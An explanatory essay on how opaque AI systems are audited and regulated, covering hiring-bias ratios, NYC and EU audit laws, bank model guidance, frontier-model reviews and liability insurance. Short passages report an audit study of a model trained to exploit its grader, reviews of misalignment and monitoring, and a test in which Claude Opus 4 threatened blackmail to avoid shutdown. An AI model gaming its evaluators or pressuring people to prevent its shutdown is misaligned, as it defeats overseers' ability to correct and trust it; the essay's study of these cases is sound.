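The simplest outside test requires only a list of who passed. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply through an employer's automated filter, and 30 women and 50 men pass. The ratio of their selection rates is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. Under a guideline they adopted in 1978, American federal agencies generally treat a ratio below four fifths, or 0.8, as evidence of adverse impact on the less successful group. The filter would have reached 0.8 if 40 women had passed.

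This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If the filter were equally likely to pass women and men, a gap of 20 or more people would appear in fewer than 1 in 100 such samples. If only 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men had passed, the ratio would be the same, but chance alone would produce a gap of two or more people about half the time.

The ratio does not reveal what caused the gap. Perhaps the women and men applied for different jobs:

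| Job | Women who passed | Men who passed |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | 15 of 25 (60%) | 45 of 75 (60%) |
| Clerk | 15 of 75 (20%) | 5 of 25 (20%) |
| Both jobs | 30 of 100 (30%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |

In this case the filter passes women and men at the same rate for each job, and the gap arises because most of the women applied for the job with the lower pass rate. An auditor should therefore calculate the ratio for each job as well as for the whole company.

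If the gap persists within each job, the auditor can change one detail at a time in the applications and run them again. Suppose giving the 70 rejected women male names lets only one of them through. Removing career breaks from everyone's applications, however, lets through 17 more women and 2 more men. The selection rates would then be 47 and 52 per cent, and the ratio about 0.9. The auditor would have found, without opening the model, that the filter's treatment of career breaks accounts for most of the gap.

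Whether the employer may reject people for career breaks is a separate question. Under American discrimination law, an employer can defend a practice that disadvantages women by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. The employer might compare the performance of recruits with and without breaks, but it has no performance records for the people it rejected, and a complete account of the filter's internals would not supply them.

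### What outside tests miss

An outside test covers only the inputs that the auditor tries. A CV filter with 40 yes-or-no inputs has about 1.1 trillion combinations, and trying them all at a thousand tests a second would take almost 35 years. If the filter rejects anyone whose CV mentions a particular trade union, thousands of tests on other CVs would not reveal that rule. Auditors also tend to look for familiar problems. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent audits concentrate on consequential settings such as hiring, and that discovering new harms gets too little attention.

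*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case against relying on outside tests alone. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the most advanced proprietary systems had mostly just queried them and read the outputs. The paper warns that a developer that knows the tests can adjust its system to pass them without fixing the underlying flaw. Volkswagen did something similar with software that recognised official emissions tests and cut its diesel cars' pollution only during those tests. Researchers exposed the cheating by measuring emissions on the road, which was also an outside test, but one the company had not prepared for.

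Auditors who can only query a system also can't tell whether its behavior comes from the model or from the software around it. A chatbot may refuse to give instructions for making a poison only because a filter blocks the answer. If the developer then sells the model to customers without the filter, an audit of the chatbot will have made the model seem safer than it is.

Casper and colleagues distinguish these forms of access:

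| Form of access | What the auditor can use | What it helps to detect | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Queries and outputs | Error rates, gaps between groups, changes that alter a result | Rare failures, flaws behind a filter, systems tuned to pass the test |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of different outputs | Near misses that the final output conceals | Most of the internal mechanism |
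| White-box | The whole model, including the right to train it further | Hidden abilities and failures that are hard to find by guessing | The developer's reasons, and whatever current tools cannot interpret |
| Outside-the-box | Documents, code, training data, logs and the developer's own test results | Unsuitable data, skipped tests, rejected alternatives | Behaviour that nobody recorded, and false or incomplete records |

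White-box access helps even an auditor who does not understand the network. The auditor can calculate which small changes to an input would push the output furthest in a chosen direction, and use this to search for failures instead of guessing. The auditor can also train a copy of the model a little further. If this brings back an ability that the developer thought it had removed, the ability had remained hidden in the model.

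A later experiment gave some support to this argument. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to exploit known errors in the system that graded its answers, and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the team that could only query it failed. Four teams are too few for a firm conclusion, and the experiment doesn't show whether the internals or the training data mattered more, because the successful teams had both.

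*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have at least black-box access. Outside tests provide evidence about the specific system, work for any kind of model and are easy to repeat. The paper goes too far in calling their results "guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice, because the audited version may differ from the one that customers use. Its position is still compatible with that of Casper and colleagues, because queries may be enough to measure a hiring filter's pass rates but not to establish that a model has no dangerous abilities.

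Secrecy is a weaker objection to internal access than it may seem, because a developer can let auditors run any analysis they like on its own computers without letting them copy the model. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access. They also ask auditors to state what access they had and which methods they used, since the claim that a system passed an audit means little without this information.

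### New York City's bias audits

New York City was the first jurisdiction to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may use an automated hiring tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* states that the employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

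The auditor divides each group's selection rate by that of the most successful group, as in the example above. The law covers race and sex but not age, so the audit would not have addressed Derek Mobley's age claim against Workday. According to *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024), the law requires nothing more of an employer that finds a disparity. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.6 and keep using the filter, although the figure might help someone sue the employer for discrimination. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* adds that the law does not specify what access or evidence the auditor must have.

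When a tool gives scores instead of passing or rejecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. *Local Law 144* (2023), a statistical critique of New York City's proposed measures, argued that they could underestimate bias. If 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten, no woman gets an interview. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, report that they also had problems with data reliability and the range of groups covered when they automated these audits.

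The larger problem is that few employers publish an audit at all. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tools only assist staff and so fall outside it. Nobody can tell from a missing report alone which of these is true. Companies resist discovery by arguing that a tool "only advises". The same argument lets them avoid an audit, and in that case the employer itself decides whether it applies.

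DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 "ineffective". *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, a software vendor's article, says the city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17. It adds that the city received only two complaints in two years, and that only 3 of the auditors' 12 test calls to the city's telephone line were directed to the right place.

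The shortage of complaints doesn't show that employers obey the law. The comptroller's newsletter, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says applicants are often unaware that AI screens them, and people rarely complain about a tool they don't know about. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* reports that the city agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. The simplest improvement would be to require every large employer to declare whether it uses an AI screening tool, since a false declaration is easier to punish than silence.

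### What platform auditors declined to assess

The EU's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms and search engines pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must have expertise in algorithms and access to all relevant data. Confidentiality must not impede the audit, although the company can remove confidential information from the published version.

At the end of 2024, 19 companies published their first DSA audit reports. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) covers most of these reports and finds that they contain little evidence about recommender systems, the algorithms that choose what users see next. In its report on YouTube, the accounting firm EY warned that algorithms may not always work as intended and may reproduce their programmers' biases. EY added that "we do not express an opinion, conclusion, nor any form of assurance" on how YouTube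 designs, operates and monitors them. KPMG's report on TikTok and Deloitte's on LinkedIn contained similar statements.

EY made this claim of opacity even though its job was to reduce opacity. The law did not require EY to vouch for every recommendation, which EY correctly said nobody can do. An auditor could create 100 test accounts, have each watch a few videos about dieting, and count how many of the next 50 recommendations promote starvation. EY did compare YouTube's code and documents with YouTube's public description of its system and found that the main factors matched. This shows that the description was accurate, but not how the system affected users.

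The auditors had a partial defence, because the detailed EU rules on these audits require tests of an algorithm only where the auditor has "reasonable doubts". Holznagel replies that existing research, press reports and whistleblowers had given them ample reason for doubt.

Several auditors also declined to assess compliance with duties that the European Commission was already investigating, because the investigations might produce contrary evidence. EY said that Facebook had cooperated fully, so lack of access was not the reason. Holznagel found no basis in the act for skipping these duties, and a pending investigation is normally a reason to examine compliance more closely.

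EY had also agreed with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to interpret the law. Where a duty was vague, EY relied on Meta's own definition. For example, the act requires platforms to handle users' complaints in a "timely" manner, which Facebook defined as 72 hours. Such an audit checks whether a company follows its own rules, though publishing the definition at least lets regulators dispute it.

FTI Consulting took a stricter approach to X. It examined duties that were under investigation and reported that it had seen no evidence of robust risk assessments. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) reports that X then hired a different auditor, BDO, instead of working on FTI's recommendations. X may have had other reasons for the change, but it could still pressure auditors who want to keep their clients to be less strict. A regulator could reduce this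 pressure by choosing the auditor itself and making the company pay.

Besides relying on audits, EU regulators can use Article 40 of the act to require a platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. The platform must still comply with such a request if an accountant refuses to give an audit opinion.

### Records and source code under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act relies more on records that companies create as they build a system. Under Article 11, the provider of a high-risk system, usually its developer, must prepare technical documentation before selling the system. The documentation must cover the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises, where the training data came from and how the system performed in tests. These are much the same records Selbst and Barocas wanted.

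Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically. Providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months, while providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. When the loan applicant complained after eight months, the bank might therefore have lawfully deleted the log of her application, even though it could still show how the developer had built the model. Even with the log, nobody could rerun the decision unless someone had also kept the old model.

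Authorities can examine the documentation and the training and testing data, but they get the source code only as a last resort. Under Article 74, they must give reasons for the request and show that they need the code to assess whether the system complies with the act. They must also have exhausted their tests and document checks, or found them insufficient. Casper and colleagues note that Google lobbied the EU in 2021, claiming that there would always be better ways than source code to verify a system's performance, such as testing its inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

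Google had a point about neural networks, whose learned rules are not in the code. But with ordinary software, reviewers may need the code to find a fault, as they did to discover that FST, New York's DNA program, sometimes dropped evidence. An authority that could request the code only after its tests looked insufficient might never have requested it.

Article 74 also mentions source code but not the trained model's parameters, which matter more in a neural network. The act lets some independent assessors examine those parameters, but most providers of hiring and credit systems assess their own products. An authority may therefore have to argue that a power to obtain "source code" includes the parameters.

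None of these duties applies yet, because they are covered by the delay to the high-risk rules that became law in July 2026. They start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. A developer that waits until then to start keeping records will be unable to reconstruct many of its earlier decisions.

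### Changes in Colorado and in American banking

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state law on AI in 2024, but repealed it before it took effect. It would have required companies to assess the impact of high-risk systems every year and to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by them. McDermott's *Colorado AI law in flux* reports that Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the law in court with support from the US Justice Department, and that a federal magistrate judge blocked its enforcement on 27 April 2026. The governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May.

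Colorado's new law applies to automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the law drops the duty of care and the yearly assessments but still requires companies to disclose information and keep records. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. The records will still help an investigator who already suspects a problem, but a yearly assessment would have made companies look for problems that nobody had reported yet.

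Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) gives 1 January 2027 as the new law's starting date, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it. LawFuel reports that the block on enforcement also covers the new law. The block lasts until two weeks after the court rules on a request that xAI will make once the state finishes its detailed rules. The law could therefore take effect before anyone can enforce it.

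American banks have been checking models that they cannot fully inspect for longer. Guidance from 2011 asked them to have people independent of a model's developers challenge its assumptions, monitor its performance and compare its predictions with what happened. If a model predicts that 50 of 1,000 borrowers will default and 90 do, the bank knows that something is wrong even if nobody understands the model. It still has to find out whether the cause is the model or a recession.

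The 2011 guidance also covered vendors that withhold their code. In such cases, a bank could rely more on changing the inputs to see how the output responds, and on comparing the model with alternatives. This is sound advice for nearly any deployer of an opaque system.

On 17 April 2026, the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators, replaced the 2011 document. It is mainly relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. Reg Report's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance* (2026) quotes one of the agencies as saying that the new guidance still discusses validating vendors' models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the regulators also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models.

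Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* reports that the new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models. A bank that scores applicants with a neural network can therefore follow it, but one that uses a language model to assess them has no equivalent guidance, even though a language model is probably harder to check.

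### When the developer holds the deployer's evidence

Many deployers owe answers about systems they did not build. In New York, the employer that uses a hiring tool is responsible for making sure that it has had an audit, even if the vendor arranges one for all its customers. The city's rule lets an employer rely on an audit of several employers' combined data if it has contributed its own data or has never used the tool. The combined result may say little about any one of them:

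| | Women who passed | Men who passed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small employer | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 |
| Large employer | 200 of 400 | 200 of 400 | 1.00 |
| Combined | 220 of 500 | 240 of 500 | 0.92 |

The small employer could publish the vendor's reassuring figure of 0.92 without knowing that its own ratio was 0.50. It can find its own ratio without the vendor's help by counting its applicants. An employer that has never done so has a poor excuse in saying that only the vendor understands the software.

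For other questions, the deployer does depend on the vendor. Article 13 of the AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to give deployers instructions that describe the system's accuracy and known risks and explain how to interpret its output and collect its logs. Article 25 will require a provider and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs. In Colorado, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the old law would have made developers and deployers jointly liable, but the new one divides liability by fault and holds developers liable only for uses they intended, advertised or agreed to. A deployer that wants to shift blame to the developer will therefore need evidence, and the developer probably holds it.

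The best time to secure that evidence is before buying the system, when the vendor still wants the sale. A useful contract would require the vendor to:

- keep each version of the model for as long as someone could challenge its decisions
- rerun disputed cases, with changes that the deployer chooses
- report error rates for the deployer's own applicants
- cooperate with an auditor or court under suitable confidentiality terms

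A small employer may lack the bargaining power to get these terms, but it can still decline to use the tool for decisions it would have to explain.

### Frontier models and evidence the public cannot see

Outside evaluators of the most advanced AI models now sometimes get much more than the query access that Casper and colleagues described in 2024, but the public may still be unable to check the evaluators' conclusions. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of its models and gave a fuller version to METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR reviewed the section on misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

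Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, described their work as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

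Anthropic could have redacted the review or vetoed its publication, but it removed nothing. Readers still cannot verify all of the reasoning, because it relies partly on examples that Anthropic left out of its public report. Those examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report could not have reached the same conclusion, however well they understood the technology.

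In November, METR published a study of how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research, after seeing extensive private data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. This is a better reason than most trade-secret claims, because a method that speeds up AI research could help a competitor and also increase the danger the report was meant to assess.

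The reason is less convincing for statements about uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. A competitor would learn little from the admission that the figure might exceed two, but the admission matters to anyone judging how close Anthropic was to a warning level. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

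Publishing the redacted evidence would not have settled everything, because even the people who saw it could not agree on exactly what it meant. METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain about it. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least tell where its conclusions rest on trust.

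Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who writes about AI risk, thinks much of the talk about auditing AI companies is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Cotra points out that the companies do not usually make structured, standardised claims that anyone can cleanly verify, and that the field has no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. An auditor can check a hiring filter's ratio of 0.6 because everyone agrees how to calculate it, but there is no similar calculation for "the risk is low". A developer could make a narrower claim, such as that its monitoring system caught 95 of 100 violations that an outside team had planted in its logs. The auditor could repeat that test with new violations without knowing how the model or the monitor works.

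## Arguments to lawmakers and insurers about what can be demanded

Lawmakers and insurers have to make decisions before accidents happen, while a judge can wait for the evidence about a particular one. Lawmakers decide what every developer must be able to explain, and insurers set premiums. Both hear the claim that AI is a black box from people who draw opposite conclusions from it.

### Duties that companies call infeasible

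Google made the industry's case in a 2019 white paper, *Perspectives on Issues in AI Governance*. The company accepted that people often need explanations, but pointed out that more detailed ones can add expense and reduce speed and accuracy. It asked governments for guidance on particular uses and for minimum standards in each sector, rather than one demanding standard for everything.

Some duties are infeasible. The European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act required that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "fully understand" its capacities and limitations. Nobody fully understands the limitations of a deep neural network, so a strict court could have read this as a ban on using one in a high-risk system. The final act asks overseers to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations". A radiologist can do that by learning, for example, that a system misses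 one in ten small tumours and that nobody has tested it on children.

A more doubtful example is *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that opacity is "literally a legal blocker" to some uses of AI, such as mortgage assessments, where the law requires explainable decisions. But an American lender may use a neural network if the lender can reliably identify the main reasons for each refusal. The obstacle is real for a lender that can't, perhaps because its language model gives a different answer each time it assesses the same application.

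Amodei also opposed requiring companies to examine their models' internals, at least for now, because the methods were so new that he could not say what a law should require. He preferred requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability research to test their models. His reasoning is sound for examining internals, but it doesn't apply to older and simpler duties, such as measuring error rates, keeping records and rerunning a decision with corrected data.

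Other objections are mainly about cost. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI developers, told the legislator behind a California AI bill that the bill would create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles". Cost may be a good reason to vote against a bill, but it doesn't make compliance impossible. If a company calls a bill "infeasible", a legislator can ask which requirement it can't meet and what happened when it tried.

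### The claim that researchers had solved the problem

In 2023 Andreessen Horowitz told a UK House of Lords inquiry that although safety advocates often call AI models black boxes, "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", a passage quoted in If Anyone Builds It's *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*. The firm had sent the same sentence to President Biden. Its submission to the Lords, *Andreesen Horowitz—written evidence on Large Language Models*, also warned that overbearing regulation could hand technological leadership to China, and argued that academics need open-source models because they can't afford to build their own.

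If Anyone Builds It is the companion website to a book that calls for a stop to the development of superhuman AI, so it is not a neutral source. But the people it quotes against the firm include some of the firm's allies. Martin Casado, a partner who had made the same claim at a US Senate forum, later conceded that it was untrue. The programmer John Carmack, who had signed the statement, said he hadn't proofread it and the sentence was "clearly incorrect". Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, thought almost any machine learning researcher should have known the claim was untrue. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he described the models his team studies as "mysterious black boxes". According to the website, nobody is known to have corrected the record with either government.

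The firm could have made a truthful argument for open models. Publishing a model's parameters ends the secrecy around them and lets outside researchers test the model and train it further, but the parameters are just as hard to follow as before. A legislator who believed the submission might have dropped a testing requirement, thinking that anyone could now read a model's reasons.

### Developers who say they do not understand their systems

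Amodei started from the opposite premise, that developers "do not understand how our own AI creations work". He wrote that outsiders are often alarmed to learn this and are right to be. A developer can't rule out that its model tends to deceive people, and it discovers ways of tricking the model into giving dangerous information only by trying them.

He called for much more research, and bet that within five to ten years a scan of a model's internals would reliably diagnose its problems, but feared that AI would advance faster. Anthropic's goal was to reliably detect most model problems by 2027, though its interpretability team has since turned to narrower work. The essay also described a commercial motive, since Anthropic hoped that interpretability would win it customers in industries that place a high value on explanations.

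Amodei and Andreessen Horowitz both wanted light regulation, though they disagreed completely about the facts. Andreessen Horowitz thought there was nothing left to fix, while Amodei thought nobody yet knew what to require. A legislator therefore can't infer the right rule from the state of the science alone.

In *The Black Box Myth*, Salvaggio (2025) accuses the industry of pretending not to know things about its systems. His opening example is a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to blackmail an engineer. The testers had given the model emails revealing that the engineer planned to shut it down and implying that he was having an affair. They knew a good deal about why the model made the threat, even if they could not trace it through the network. But a developer who knows what prompted one threat still doesn't know what else would prompt one, which was Amodei's concern.

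No court appears to have held a developer liable because of an admission like Amodei's. American rules of evidence would usually let a claimant use such an admission, since a company can't exclude its own chief executive's statements as hearsay. The admission would be most useful against a company that claimed it had no reason to expect surprises. But such a general statement is weak evidence that a particular kind of harm was foreseeable, and the company could cite the same essay to show that it had warned the public and that its competitors didn't understand their systems any better.

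Statements about what a company chose to do are more damaging. Matthew Raine's 16-year-old son killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT, and the family is suing OpenAI. In September 2025, Raine told a Senate hearing that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had spoken of releasing AI systems and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". A jury can judge whether that approach to releasing systems was reasonable without understanding neural networks.

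### People and medicines as black boxes

The philosopher Alex John London gave the best-known defence of unexplained AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). He pointed out that doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and that they still prescribe lithium without being sure why it stabilises mood, because both drugs work. He also argued that insisting on explanations could harm patients, because doctors have often trusted a plausible theory over evidence. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, believing this would prevent sudden death. In 1989, a trial found that patients who took either of two of these drugs died more often than those on a placebo.

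London would let hospitals use an opaque system only for tasks on which testing has shown it to be accurate and reliable. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) also prioritizes verification and calls for a "calibrated verification regime" for deploying AI.

A company that cites medicines as a precedent should also accept the obligations that come with selling them. The maker of a new drug normally has to run trials on patients before selling it and report side effects afterwards. Few AI systems face similar requirements, and a good score on old records is no substitute for trials, as the Pittsburgh pneumonia case showed. A developer can also replace a model overnight, leaving trial results only for a version no longer in use, whereas a drug remains the same molecule.

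The comparison is weaker outside medicine. Doctors and patients mostly agree that survival is a good result, and a hospital can count who survives. A parole board has no such measure, because its records show who was rearrested rather than who reoffended, and they can't show how the people it kept in prison would have behaved if released.

*Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* (2019), by John Zerilli and colleagues, argues that critics hold software to a higher standard than people, since a judge only has to give reasons for a sentence. People also often misreport why they decided something. The paper proposes that algorithms, too, should explain their decisions by giving reasons. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants a company to trace a decision through every parameter, but the Court of Justice does not require that.

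In a 2022 reply, *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended the double standard, arguing that some situations require more transparency from algorithms than from people. They applied this to automated transport. Suppose that a few stickers on a stop sign make a self-driving car read it as a speed limit. Every car with the same software has the same fault. A human driver might explain such a mistake by saying "I thought the limit was 45", but engineers need to know which feature misled the network so that they can find other signs that would have the same effect.

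Lawmakers can also fairly demand tests of software that would be impossible to run on people. A developer can easily run a model a thousand times with one fact changed, but nobody could make Loomis's judge decide the sentence again without the COMPAS score.

### What the public would give up for accuracy

Two British citizens' juries considered this choice in February 2019. Van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report that 36 people, chosen to resemble the English population, spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing four uses of AI. For each use they chose between three systems. The 36 votes were as follows:

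| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplants | Recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than human experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

One juror compared receiving a kidney to winning the lottery, where people only need to know that they won. In the other two scenarios, jurors cared more about learning from a decision and finding bias in the system. The sample is small, and the juries sometimes disagreed. In the recruitment scenario, 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose the middle system, while those in Manchester split evenly between all three.

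*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 participants. In the first, 170 Americans read about 20 uses of AI and rated from 1 to 5 how important it was that the AI be explainable, "even if it performs accurately". The median rating was 5 for parole reviews and 2 for organising photos. Half the participants read that the AI made the decision and half that it only recommended one. The median rating across all uses was 4 in both groups, so these participants would probably give little weight to a company's claim that its tool "only advises".

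Representative samples of 258 Americans and 246 Britons rated the importance of explanations at 3.70 and 3.68 on average. In both countries, ratings were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. The researchers then asked 84 people about tasks such as allocating vaccines and reviewing insurance claims, varying the stakes and the scarcity of resources separately. High stakes and scarcity each made explanations more important to people. But when participants in the last experiments had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they chose accuracy, even when stakes were high and resources were scarce.

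The two projects agree about medicine but seem to conflict about criminal justice, where the stakes are high and most jurors rejected the most accurate system. The jurors' five days of discussion may explain the difference, or they may have had more doubts about what "accurate" means when a system predicts crime. People in both projects took the systems' accuracy for granted, but lawmakers can't, because somebody has to find out how accurate a system is. Lawmakers also shouldn't assume that they always have to choose between accuracy and explainability.

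### Making whoever profits pay

Some people argue that because AI is opaque, liability should not depend on proving carelessness. In *Machines Without Principals* (2014), the law professor David Vladeck considered crashes of driverless cars that nobody can explain. He thought manufacturers should pay for them without proof of fault, because the injured person did nothing wrong, the manufacturer can spread the cost through its prices, and both sides avoid an expensive search for a cause that experts may never find.

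There is also an economic argument for strict liability. Even with the cut-off switch, the chemical plant's AI system leaves an expected loss of $30,000 a year that no worthwhile precaution would remove. Under negligence law, the neighbours bear that loss. If the AI system saves the plant $20,000 a year compared with a simple controller that carries no such risk, the plant will install it, even though the plant and its neighbours together end up $10,000 worse off. Under strict liability, the plant would have to pay the $30,000, so it would keep the simple controller. If the AI system saved $50,000, the plant would install it under either rule and could compensate the neighbours out of the savings.

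The usual objection to strict liability is that it discourages useful systems. This objection is strongest when most of the benefit goes to people other than the maker. Suppose a diagnostic tool saves 100 patients a year and its errors kill five who would otherwise have lived. The maker owes compensation for the five but earns nothing from the 100 beyond the price of the tool. If the compensation exceeds its profit, the maker will withdraw a product that saves far more people than it kills. American vaccine makers faced this problem in the 1980s, when lawsuits drove several of them out of the market. In 1986 Congress set up a scheme that uses a tax on vaccines to pay injured people without requiring proof of fault. A similar fund could compensate the misdiagnosed patients whom Selbst worried about.

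In October 2020, the European Parliament asked for strict liability for operators of high-risk AI, who would have had to carry insurance and pay up to €2 million for a death or injury. The Commission instead proposed presumptions about fault and later withdrew that proposal, so strict liability in the EU still falls mainly on those who make and supply defective products.

Opacity alone is a poor reason for choosing who should face strict liability. A neural network that sorts holiday photos is opaque but nearly harmless, while a mistake in a short formula for insulin doses can kill a patient. A rule based on dangerous uses would cover both opaque and simple models. Opacity better supports strict liability when a dangerous system tends to fail without leaving evidence of carelessness, because under negligence law its victims would regularly recover nothing, even when someone was careless.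 Strict liability still wouldn't help a rejected job applicant who can't show that the software caused the rejection.

Strict liability also achieves little when the company can't pay. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a proposal by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio to make AI companies carry liability insurance, as nuclear operators must. The paper notes that the American nuclear scheme is a limited model for AI because it covers only about a hundred reactors, in known places and under one regulator. Bengio's proposal also works only if someone is willing to sell the insurance.

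### Insurers and risks they cannot price

In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI liabilities from corporate policies. Tom's Hardware's *Major insurers move to avoid liability for AI lawsuits* reports that one exclusion WR Berkley proposed would bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even if AI was a minor part of the product. The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies* adds that AIG told Illinois regulators to expect more claims over generative AI. AIG also said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. Another insurer, Mosaic, covers some AI-enhanced software but not large language models. PYMNTS's *Insurers Uneasy About Covering Corporate AI Risks* quotes Mosaic's Dennis Bertram as saying "It's too much of a black box" to explain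 why.

The word "alleged" could harm injured people as well as companies. If a patient's lawyer blames an app's AI for an overdose, the insurer may refuse to pay, and the manufacturer may have little money of its own. The lawyer would then have a reason to call the app defective software and not mention AI in the complaint.

Exclusions have spread quickly since then. In January 2026 ISO, which drafts the standard forms that most American liability insurers use, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, explains that one excludes injury, property damage and harms such as defamation, another excludes only harms such as defamation, and the third excludes injury and damage from products and completed work. CSIS reports that more than 60 insurers have filed for AI exclusions this year, and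 that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of such requests by April.

Insurers may not be using the approved exclusions. Alana McMullin, a lawyer interviewed by Jergler, said in July that nobody yet knew what each insurer would do, which will become clear only as companies renew their policies. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, advised in April that many existing policies still cover losses from AI. CSIS suggests that coverage is more limited, in a table that compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight types of policy and marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. But many of those combinations wouldn't be covered even if AI weren't involved, because companies buy different policies for different losses, and a cyber policy, for example, doesn't normally cover physical injuries.

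The exclusions will also cause disputes about what counts as generative AI. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) reports that ISO's definition covers a model trained on data that can create "content or responses". An insurer could argue that the insulin app's output of "40 units" is a response, so the exclusion applies. The manufacturer would answer that nobody calls a dose calculator generative AI. John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, said that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

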